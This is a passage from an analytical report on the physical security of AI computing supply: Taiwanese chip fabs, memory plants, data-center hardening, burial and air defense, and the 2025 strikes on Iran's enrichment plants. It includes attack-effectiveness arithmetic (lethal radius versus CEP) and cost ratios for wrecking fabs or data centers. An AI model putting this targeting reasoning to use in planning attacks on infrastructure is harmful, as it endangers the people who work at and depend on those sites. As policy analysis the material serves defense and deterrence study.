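AI companies depend heavily on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and on memory plants in South Korea, and they cannot keep a spare chip factory as they can a spare electrical transformer.

### Where the chips come from

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's two newest processes, 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer, brought in 41 percent of its revenue from wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips), according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. All the wafers for these two processes came from Taiwan. The 5-nanometer family, which includes the process behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, brought in another 28 percent, and some of its wafers came from Arizona.

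Advanced packaging, the step that joins logic chips to memory, also happens mostly in Taiwan. According to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, TSMC recently began mass production at a packaging plant in the southern county of Chiayi, and the site will keep growing until about 2031. Nvidia's newest AI system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

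SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, and SK Hynix alone sold more than half of the world's supply in 2025. Micron makes its share mainly in Japan and Taiwan. Finished AI chips combine this memory with logic chips from Taiwan, so South Korea can't serve as a backup for Taiwan, and a halt in either place stops production. A war over Taiwan could also spread to the Korean peninsula.

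Forecasts of American chip production vary widely. The research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had 71 percent of the world's advanced chip capacity in 2021 and expected the United States to have 22 percent by 2030, according to Evertiq's *US to hold over 20% of advanced chip capacity by 2030* (2025). SemiMedia, a trade news site, reports another TrendForce forecast of 28 percent. President Trump has said he expects half of chip manufacturing to be American by 2029. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expects less than 15 percent of TSMC's advanced production to have moved to the United States by then, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). Lien's forecast is probably closer, judging by what TSMC's American plants make now.

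### What Arizona makes now

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona. The table shows how far it had got by early December 2026.

| Plant | Process | State |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in, production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and newer | Machines due from September 2027, production by the end of the decade |
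| Fourth fab | 2 nm and newer | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | Not yet public | Ground broken on December 4, 2026, no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction, opening planned by 2029 |

Only the first fab is producing chips. The dates come mainly from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and, for packaging, Brown's *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (2026).

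The first Arizona fab's yields (the share of chips that work) match those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix, and in 2026 it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products. It made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but Nvidia has since moved its newest AI chips to the 3-nanometer process, which Arizona won't offer until 2027. Most AI chips made in Arizona must still cross the Pacific for packaging, so if Taiwan stopped work, few plants could finish Arizona's wafers.

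Other countries are further behind. TSMC's first fab in Japan makes older types of chip, and the company plans to make 3-nanometer chips in the country in 2028. Samsung can make advanced logic in South Korea, and Intel can in Arizona, but few designers of AI chips have used either company.

TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years, which would be roughly $6 billion to $7 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of sales. It is also building faster in Taiwan, where it plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants, compared with five or six abroad.

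### Why a fab is hard to replace

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Dust, vibration or a brief change in temperature can ruin it, so the work takes place in clean rooms with constantly filtered air. Builders must install thousands of tons of pipes, pumps and ducts for a clean room before the first chipmaking machine arrives.

Replacing the machines is the next obstacle. The Dutch company ASML sold fewer than 50 of its most advanced lithography machines in each of 2024 and 2025, at about $200 million apiece. TSMC's finance chief said in October that equipment was in short supply. After a war, a government could move a ruined fab to the front of the queue, as it could with transformers, but the fab's advanced lithography machines would still all have to come from ASML.

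After crews install the machines, tuning the production lines and raising their output can take up to another year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). This stage depends on people who have done it before. In 2023, TSMC blamed a delay in Arizona on a shortage of skilled installers and sent workers from Taiwan. A war that destroyed the Taiwanese fabs might also kill or scatter those people.

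TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. TSMC builds faster at home, where it started a 1.4-nanometer fab in late 2025 and aims for mass production in 2028. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* reports that this fab, in central Taiwan, will cost $48.5 billion. Three years is therefore a fair guess for replacing one fab when suppliers, staff and money are available. Replacing most of Taiwan's fabs at once would take much longer, since TSMC's construction program is already the largest in its history.

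A smaller loss is easier to absorb. TSMC is converting some 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips and shifting work between its lines, so it could probably replace part of a lost fab's output elsewhere in Taiwan.

### Two earthquakes, a fire and a storm

The magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 3, 2024 was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs. It reported that more than 70 percent of its machines were running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It had to scrap some unfinished wafers, but it lost none of its most advanced lithography machines, and no fab lost power. After insurance, the earthquake cost TSMC about NT$3 billion, less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue.

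On January 21, 2025, a weaker earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, struck near Tainan, where TSMC makes many of its most advanced chips. It cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion, because it struck closer to the fabs, but the loss was still well under 1 percent of the quarter's revenue.

These recoveries are encouraging for fabs hit by shaking, which their engineers had planned for. They are poor evidence of how fabs would recover in a war, because power, water and roads kept working and foreign suppliers could send parts and engineers the next day.

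Two accidents in 2021 are more like an attack, although both plants made older kinds of chip. A fire at a Renesas fab in Naka, Japan, burned about 5 percent of one clean-room floor. Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent people to help, and Renesas restarted production in about a month and returned to its earlier output in about three. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm and needed more than a month to get back to normal. So a small fire or a sudden power cut can disrupt a fab for longer than a major earthquake.

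A blockade could stop Taiwan's fabs without damaging them, because the island imports nearly all its energy and many of the gases and chemicals used to make chips. The fighting in the Gulf was a mild test of these supply lines. TSMC's finance chief called the effects manageable because the company buys from many places and keeps safety stocks, according to ChinaTechNews' *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). Buying from many places would help little in a blockade that kept ships from docking.

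### Losing growth rather than computing power

A strike on a data center immediately destroys some of the existing computing power. A halt at a chip factory stops the supply of new chips, but those already in data centers keep running.

Suppose the world's AI computing power would normally double every *D* months, and production stops for *T* months. With new chips, the total would have grown by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*). Without them it stays where it was, so at the end of the halt the world has this fraction of what it expected:

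2^(−*T*/*D*)

If *D* is 10 and *T* is 12, the answer is about 44 percent.

Nine months is a better current value for *D*. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means they double every nine months. The total grew faster at first. Epoch AI found that it tripled in 2025, a doubling time of about seven and a half months. But if additions keep growing at their present rate, the total will also come to double every nine months. A more recent estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, growth of 2.6 times in a year, implies a similar doubling time.

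| Length of halt | Share of expected computing power, *D* = 9 | Share if *D* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 74% |
| 6 months | 63% | 55% |
| 12 months | 40% | 30% |
| 24 months | 16% | 9% |

The lower rows are less reliable because a shortage of electricity or money might have slowed growth anyway. The formula also assumes that no chips wear out. If 5 percent of them failed or were retired during a 12-month halt, the 40 percent figure would fall to about 38 percent, though owners would probably keep using old chips that they now replace early.

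If chip production stopped for a little under two months, the world would have about 13 percent less computing power than expected, roughly the same loss as from destroying the five largest AI data centers. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom ships as much computing power in about ten weeks as the largest AI data center, Colossus 2, contains.

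Data centers might keep receiving new chips for some months after the fabs stopped, since finished wafers would still be moving through packaging and server assembly. Recovery would also be delayed, because a restarted fab needs about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips.

If some factories keep working, the loss is smaller. When a fraction *s* of new computing power stops, the world ends up with (1 − *s*) + *s* × 2^(−*T*/*D*) of the expected total. Suppose the United States does have 22 percent of capacity in 2030, makes the same share of AI chips and can package them at home. A 12-month halt everywhere else would then leave the world with 53 percent of the expected total, compared with 40 percent if every factory stopped. That is a useful improvement, but the United States would still depend heavily on factories abroad.

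The effect on the balance between rivals may matter more than the effect on total computing power. American clusters had about five times the performance of Chinese ones in May 2025. If chips stopped reaching American companies while China kept doubling its computing power every year, China would need a little over two years to catch up. Catching up would probably take longer than that, because perhaps a third of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, most of them made in the same Taiwanese fabs.

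A long halt in chip production would also make every existing data center more valuable. A company that lost a site in normal times could replace its chips, though slowly, but during a halt it could not replace them at any price. Attackers would therefore have more to gain from hitting data centers, and governments would have more reason to defend them.

### Do the fabs protect Taiwan?

In 2000, the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan has a "silicon shield". Taiwan makes so many of the world's chips, he wrote, that an attack would paralyze the world economy, so China would hold back. AMEET (2026), in *반도체는 대만의 방패가 될 수 있을까*, retells the argument and warns that the shield would only partly deter China.

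Taiwan's chip factories could deter a Chinese attack because China might fear the economic damage to itself or expect the United States to fight for its chip supply. Both effects depend on how much China's leaders value Taiwan, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China wants unification regardless of any economic benefit. Xi Jinping told Trump in May 2026 that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries.

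The opposing argument is that the fabs are worth capturing. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a Chinese government-linked research center, said China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, though she was not speaking for the government. Chinese regulators have since been weighing a rule that would stop Huawei, Alibaba and other companies from having advanced chips made abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that such a rule would make little sense if Beijing wanted Taiwan for its fabs.

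That evidence weakens the shield too, because China loses less when TSMC stops if it has learned to do without TSMC. China stopping the fabs seems a more serious worry than China seizing them. Occupying them would probably gain China little, but stopping them would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones, and China would not need to capture a working factory to do that.

Taiwanese officials make the case for the fabs mostly to Washington. Former president Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase "silicon shield" in an American journal in 2021. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, published an article there calling Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in AI, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan rejects possibility of transferring 40% of the island's semiconductor capacity* reports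 that the government has rejected American calls to move 40 percent of the island's chip capacity. The economy minister said in July that TSMC planned 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, more than the United States would ever build, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

Some Americans see a danger in this dependence. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns his country against letting the chips draw it in. According to Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, former White House official David Feith accepts that Taiwan's role in AI is irreplaceable for now, but told a Taipei forum that spending too little on defense would be a concern. The two views agree more than they seem to, since relying on chips alone to deter an invasion would be a large risk.

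### Proposals to disable the fabs

In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. China would then know in advance that it could not capture them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely, which would serve the same purpose with less damage.

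Taiwanese officials have opposed the idea of destroying TSMC's factories. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that nobody needed to blow up TSMC because it could not run without foreign materials and equipment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made the same point, saying that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable. In 2023, after an American congressman talked about destroying the factories, the defense minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

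Chen's argument seems right, and it makes the threat largely unnecessary. The threat also would not deter a China that wants the island for political reasons or would be content to see the fabs stop. In a crisis, Taiwan's government might have to disable the fabs before troops landed to be sure of succeeding, and it could then lose its largest industry to a false alarm. Remote disabling would at least leave a chance of reversing the mistake.

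### Fabs and the five conditions

Fabs meet the first two of the five conditions drawn from the air-base studies more clearly than data centers do. They cannot move, their locations are well known, and they are fragile relative to their price. An attacker that spent $500 million to wreck a $48.5 billion fab would pay about one dollar for every hundred destroyed, compared with Wohlstetter's ratio of one to ten for bombers. Having fabs in several Taiwanese cities helps after a local earthquake, but an attacker could hit them all in one war.

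Chip fabs largely fail the third condition in a short war. If all AI chip production stopped for six weeks, the world would end up with about 11 percent less computing power than expected, but because chips take time to package and assemble, most of the shortfall would appear only after the fighting ended. Armies would keep using the chips they had. In a war or technological competition that lasted years, the fabs would easily meet the third condition. They meet the fourth in either case, because rebuilding a destroyed fab takes at least about three years.

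On the fifth, destroying a fab, like destroying a training cluster, disarms nobody. The incentive to do it is preventive. If the Chinese government expected the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI within a year or two, it might think it had to stop the supply of chips before factories in Arizona could replace more of it. That motive is weaker if Beijing expects the contest to last decades, since Chinese factories may catch up without a war. Beijing would also have to weigh the near certainty of an economic crisis and the risk of fighting the United States.

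## Hardening and defending fixed sites

The United States put most of its land-based long-range missiles in silos, which are concrete shafts in the ground with heavy lids. An enemy can find a silo on a satellite photograph, so the missile's survival depends mostly on the strength of the shaft. Strategists used a short formula to estimate that protection, and the same formula helps explain how well concrete could protect a data center.

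### The arithmetic of a silo

Two distances matter. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which a weapon still destroys its target. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo:

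1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

The second term is the chance that the warhead lands too far away to destroy the target. The formula gives a 50 percent chance of destroying it when LR equals CEP, 94 percent (1 − 0.5⁴) when LR is twice the CEP, and 16 percent when LR is half the CEP.

Concrete protects a site by shrinking a weapon's lethal radius. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) applied the same formula to parked bombers under attack by half-megaton missiles with a CEP of three nautical miles. The last column of the table shows the result for those figures.

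| Protection for the bomber | Lethal radius (feet) | Chance that one missile destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,400 | 47% |
| Underground shelter that resists 55 pounds per square inch | 3,600 | 2.7% |
| Shelter that fails only in or beside the crater | 600 | Under 0.1% |

The middle kind of shelter would have cost about $567,000. Nobody knew what the strongest kind would cost, or whether anyone could build it.

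These shelters worked because the missiles were inaccurate. Wohlstetter and Hoffman also considered a 25-megaton bomb dropped by a skilled bomber crew, with a lethal radius of 1,800 feet and a CEP of 1,500 feet. The formula gives such a bomb a 63 percent chance of destroying even the strongest shelter.

Accuracy matters more than explosive power because a blast spreads out in three dimensions, so the lethal radius (LR) grows only with the cube root of the yield. Making a warhead eight times as powerful doubles LR/CEP, and so does making the missile twice as accurate, which halves its CEP.

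### The alarm over silos in the 1970s

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, and in 1977 it started testing a better guidance system. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) sets out the calculation that alarmed Washington. A half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 meters of an American silo to destroy it, and American analysts put the new Soviet CEP, the radius within which half the warheads should land, at about 250 meters. One warhead would destroy a silo 63 percent of the time and two would do so 86 percent of the time, so 2,000 warheads could destroy nearly 90 percent of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. People called this threat the "window of vulnerability", and it became the main argument for a new generation of American missiles.

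Bunn and Tsipis thought the danger was exaggerated. If only 75 percent of Soviet missiles worked properly, the chance that two warheads would destroy a silo fell to 72 percent. Some errors, such as a mistake in the map of the earth's gravity or an unexpected wind over the silos, would also affect many missiles in the same way. Firing 2,000 warheads would not average out an error they all shared, so common-cause failure can hurt an attacker as well as a defender. They concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident of destroying much more than half the missiles in the silos.

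Soviet records later showed that the missiles were also less accurate than the Americans had believed. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) found that the improved missiles had a CEP of 350 to 400 meters in tests. At 400 meters and the same 75 percent reliability, two warheads would have destroyed a silo only about 43 percent of the time. Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. An attack on silos would also have left American bombers and submarines untouched. Snyder writes that the debate was "mostly resolved by doing nothing".

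The alarm was wrong about Soviet missiles in 1980, but it was right that hardening protects less as missiles become more accurate. Snyder calculates that American cruise missiles with conventional explosives, which have a circular error probable (CEP) of less than three meters, would typically have a well above 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. Whether hardening built today will still protect a site in twenty years therefore depends on how accurate other countries' weapons become.

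### Walls, nets and spare parts

A data hall is many times wider than the CEP of a modern cruise missile, so a missile that works and gets past the defenses will almost certainly hit it. The owner can still influence how much damage each hit does and how long repairs take.

Small drones carry little explosive, and much of their damage comes afterward from fire, water and failed cooling, as at Amazon's Gulf sites. Solid walls between halls, good drainage and separate cooling for each hall would help keep a fire in one hall from closing the building. Nets and screens can make a drone explode before it reaches the roof. Cheap protection of this kind roughly halved the damage from indirect hits in the Ukrainian tests, but it does little against a missile with a warhead of several hundred kilograms, which can destroy an ordinary wall and whatever is behind it.

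Spare parts help after any attack that leaves most of the chips intact. Industry sources told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Yandex would need up to six months to replace the equipment that Ukrainian drones had knocked out, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). A company can afford to store a few transformers, but keeping spares for a tenth of the servers and network equipment at a one-gigawatt site would tie up about $2.6 billion in hardware that loses value every month.

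Whether these measures are worth the money depends on the odds of an attack. A measure that adds 1 percent to the price of a $38 billion site costs $380 million, and it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the whole site by more than one percentage point. Such a measure is easy to justify within range of Iranian drones. In Ohio the total chance of losing the site may be less than 1 percent, so a company would probably skip the measure unless a government with more at stake paid for it or required it.

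In October 2026 Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations that sort critical data centers into three categories by the harm an attack could do. The top category covers sites whose loss could disrupt important government functions for an hour or more, and the ministry wants those underground or in bunkers. It also recommends reinforcing buildings, making them harder to see from the air, and adding electronic warfare equipment. The recommendations apply to new and existing data centers, whoever owns them.

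### Burying a gigawatt

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known case against burying data centers. It proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The threat would lose much of its force if a country could put its data centers under a mountain. The paper argues that this is infeasible in practice because construction would take three to five times as long as usual, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and give a rival years to sabotage the work. It also argues that cooling would be harder than in any existing underground site, and that increasing the number of chips tenfold would be nearly impossible once the cavern was finished.

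The cost estimate seems high for the sites that companies are building now. If burying a one-gigawatt site multiplied the $12 billion cost of its land, buildings and utilities by five, the whole site would cost $86 billion instead of $38 billion. On the same assumption, a buried site the size of Microsoft's planned Wisconsin campus would cost just under $200 billion. A five-gigawatt site would cost about $430 billion, but even above ground it would cost $190 billion.

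The delay is a stronger objection. The largest data centers now take under two years to build. Building underground takes three to five times as long, which means up to ten years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips Robins et al.) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. That suggests about $5 billion for each year of delay at a gigawatt site, so a four-year delay would cost roughly half as much as the site itself. An owner could dig first and order the newest chips last to avoid filling the cavern with old hardware, but would still have to guess years ahead how much power and cooling those chips would need.

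Nobody seems to have published an engineering study of a gigawatt AI site underground. The best evidence comes from the handful of underground data centers that already exist, most of which use old mines, caves or military shelters (Miller 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*). Bahnhof, a Swedish internet company, runs one in a 1943 civil defense bunker about 100 feet below Stockholm. The records company Iron Mountain runs another in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania.

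Lefdal, in a Norwegian mine, is more useful for comparison because it houses powerful computers. Its main level has 14 "streets" of servers off a 300-meter avenue. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* reports an executive's claim that reusing the mine costs 40 to 50 percent as much as building a data center above ground. This is a seller's figure and assumes that the mine already exists, but it suggests that burial need not be very expensive where a suitable mine is available. Space may not be a major obstacle either. Lefdal can cool racks that use 300 kilowatts each, and at that density a gigawatt of hardware would fit in about 3,300 racks.

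Removing the heat is harder. Lefdal draws cold water from a fjord through 12 heat exchangers that together can remove 90 megawatts of heat, according to BeBeez. A one-gigawatt site would need about 134 such exchangers. If the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius in them, the site would need 24 cubic meters every second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes.

A buried site also cannot seal itself off and keep running until an attack ends, because it must get rid of its heat. A gigawatt of heat would warm an underground reservoir of a million cubic meters, a cube 100 meters on each side, by 20 degrees Celsius in less than a day. The surrounding rock would help little because it conducts heat slowly. Cold War bunkers and silos did not have this problem, since a missile waiting to be launched produces hardly any heat. A deep cavern can protect the chips, but the site will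 stop if it loses its cooling water or outside power.

Seawater could easily cool a data center placed entirely on the seabed. But hardware is much easier to maintain in a mine, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), and a frontier site has many thousands of parts that can fail.

Burying part of a site seems more practical. When Lefdal raised its power supply from 20 to 80 megawatts, it put the new transformers in separate halls inside the mountain, partly to protect them from drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. An AI company could do the same with its control equipment and a copy of its model weights, which take up very little room, but it should still compare prices. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* reports quotes of $45 million and $64 million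 for small bunkers with executive suites. In the same article, computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu says that spreading data among several sites gives good protection for a fraction of the cost.

The next evidence may come from Russia, where Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, plans underground data centers and is discussing one with the mining company Nornickel, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026).

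### Shooting down the attacker

Critics of active defense usually object that the interceptor costs more than the drone. A modern Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, while Robotics Press' *Iranian Shahed Strikes Cost Amazon $150 Million* prices the Iranian drones at $30,000 each, so one interceptor costs as much as about 130 drones.

The defender should compare the interceptor's price with the cost of the damage it prevents. If the Robotics Press figure of $150 million is roughly right, the three Amazon sites lost an average of about $50 million each. Firing a $4 million interceptor is then worthwhile whenever the drone has more than an 8 percent chance of doing that much damage. For a hall full of AI chips, the threshold would be far lower.

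The main difficulty is interceptor supply. A country can run out of interceptors in a long war, and any it fires to protect a data center can't be used to defend its cities and air bases. According to RUSI, Iran's strikes on data centers served several aims, including using up air defense stocks. Cheaper defenses ease the problem. Ukraine, for example, uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Jamming costs almost nothing per use, but it fails against drones that need no radio signal.

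No defense stops everything. If a defense has a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, it has a 35 percent chance of stopping all of a group of ten and a 4 percent chance of stopping all of a group of thirty. On average, three of the thirty get through. Three nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe for a Cold War city, but three conventionally armed drones might destroy only a few rooms of a well-divided data center campus, so an imperfect defense is worth much more to the data center.

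Gulf states had good air defenses in 2026, but used them to guard other things. Early in the Iran war, the Gulf monarchies did not class data centers as strategic sites, according to Statement's *Middle East*, which draws on CNBC. Amazon asked the governments of the UAE and Bahrain for better protection, and other companies reportedly joined the request. It isn't publicly clear what they received. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, argues that a five-gigawatt campus deserves the same layered defense as the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states already protect. The number of sites makes this difficult, though. Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, according to QOSHE's *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026), and a battery guarding one of them may be too far away to protect the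 others.

American data centers have even less protection of this kind. Private companies may install sensors to detect drones but may not shoot them down or jam them, so they depend on the government for that. Axios reported that nearly 3,000 more data centers were planned or under construction in late 2025, and that earlier drone scares had shown that countermeasures were poor. The government could not defend them all and would have little reason to defend most of them.

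Missile defense is affordable for the few sites that matter most. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1 billion, less than 3 percent of the price of a gigawatt campus. A government could reasonably charge a company for protecting its commercial interests and pay for the defense itself where its armed forces rely on the site. Payment would not create more batteries, however, so a company that outbid a city for one would make the public less safe. A missile launcher is also a lawful target in war, so placing one beside a civilian data center gives an enemy a legal reason to fire toward it.

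### Which attackers each measure stops

The table assumes a saboteur inside the country with small weapons or a staff badge, a regional power with many drones and some missiles, and a superpower that can keep firing heavy, accurate missiles for weeks.

| Measure | Saboteur | Regional power | Superpower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards and staff vetting | Stop many attempts | No effect | No effect |
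| Nets, stronger walls, separate halls | Limit the damage | Limit drone damage, do little against heavy missiles | Little effect |
| Spare power and cooling equipment | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage if the attacks stop | Little use once the chips are gone |
| Jamming and cheap interceptors | Stop some smuggled drones | Stop most drones | Little effect on missiles |
| Long-range missile defense | No effect | Stops many missiles while stocks last | Delays the loss |
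| Deep burial | Stops drones, but not insiders | Protects the chips, but not outside power and water | Raises the price of an attack |

Cheap measures help most against weaker attackers, who are also the most likely to strike, because a superpower that bombed another's data centers would risk nuclear war. A company that has walls, spare transformers and some defense against drones has most of the protection it can sensibly pay for. These measures do little to stop an employee who can walk into the control room and sabotage the site. Burying the site would not stop an insider either, and would make the person harder for police to reach.

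Against a superpower, burial is the only measure in the table that might save the chips. The attacker would need nuclear weapons or its heaviest conventional bombs, like those the United States dropped on Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow in 2025. A government that would risk a limited strike on an above-ground data center might hesitate to use a nuclear weapon on a buried one. The attacker could also strike before the cavern was finished.

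## Iran's buried enrichment plants and the strikes on them

Iran buried its uranium enrichment plants because it expected an enemy to bomb them, and Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Nobody has yet built a frontier AI site underground, so these plants are the closest thing to a test of how well burial protects an expensive, fixed site from a much stronger enemy.

### What the plants do, and why Iran dug deeper

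An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Its centrifuges are tubes that spin a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To make power station fuel, at 5 percent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms, leaving 140 atoms in total. Reaching 20 percent means removing another 105, and reaching 60 percent another 23 or so. Reaching weapons grade, at about 90 percent, then means removing only about four more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, but a country with 60 percent uranium has done nearly all the work and could finish it in a small plant.

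In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Its main halls are several meters underground, beneath concrete and earth. Iran then built a second plant, Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom, with an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock above it. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about Fordow in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders made it public. Iran said that Natanz was under threat of attack and that it wanted a plant that could keep enriching uranium if Natanz was bombed.

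Protection cost Iran a lot of capacity. Natanz had room for about 50,000 centrifuges and Fordow for about 3,000.

### Iraq, Syria and Stuxnet

Iran had good reason to expect an attack. In June 1981 eight Israeli fighter-bombers destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that stood above ground. Iraq then expanded a secret enrichment program, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one.

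Israel's attack on a reactor in the Syrian desert in September 2007 looks like a clearer success. Syria cleared away the ruins, and there is no public sign that it tried again. But American officials said North Korea had helped build the reactor, so Syria may have had little expertise of its own to rebuild it. Civil war also broke out in Syria less than four years later.

Governments have also tried sabotage. Stuxnet, a malicious computer program discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. Iran replaced them within months and did not go to war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, gives Stuxnet as a model for covertly degrading a rival's AI training. Stuxnet supports the view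 that such an operation carries low risk, but it also shows how short the delay can be once the victim notices.

### Two weeks in June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing the next day and continued until June 24. It hit Natanz, Isfahan and other nuclear sites, and killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran had converted uranium into gas at Isfahan and kept much of its enriched stock there.

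At Natanz, Israeli strikes destroyed the above-ground electrical supply. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said the sudden loss of power had probably wrecked many of the underground centrifuges, because a centrifuge spinning at full speed can break if it slows down uncontrollably.

Israel had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow, but the United States did. On June 22 seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, 30,000-pound bombs that nobody had used in war before. Twelve fell on Fordow and two on Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. According to press reports, America's top general told senators that Iran's tunnels at Isfahan were too deep for the 30,000-pound bombs to work.

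### How much the bombs destroyed

President Trump said the same night that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. In an early assessment that was leaked, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran by only a few months. The director of the CIA said that rebuilding would take years, and in early July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission judged that Fordow no longer worked and that Iran's ability to build a bomb had been set back "many years". Grossi agreed that the damage was severe but thought Iran could be enriching again within months.

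Some of these estimates are compatible, because restarting a few hundred centrifuges in a new hall is much quicker than rebuilding an enrichment industry. The evidence has come to support the higher estimates of damage to the plants themselves. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left no identifiable way to make weapons-grade uranium at those plants. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been working.

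The estimates of delay are harder to judge because they depend on what Iran still has elsewhere. Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so nobody outside Iran knows how many spare centrifuges it has. The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a place where Iran might rebuild. Inspectors have never seen Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, which they had planned to visit on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the IAEA still doesn't know its exact location or whether it holds any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

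### The uranium nobody can find

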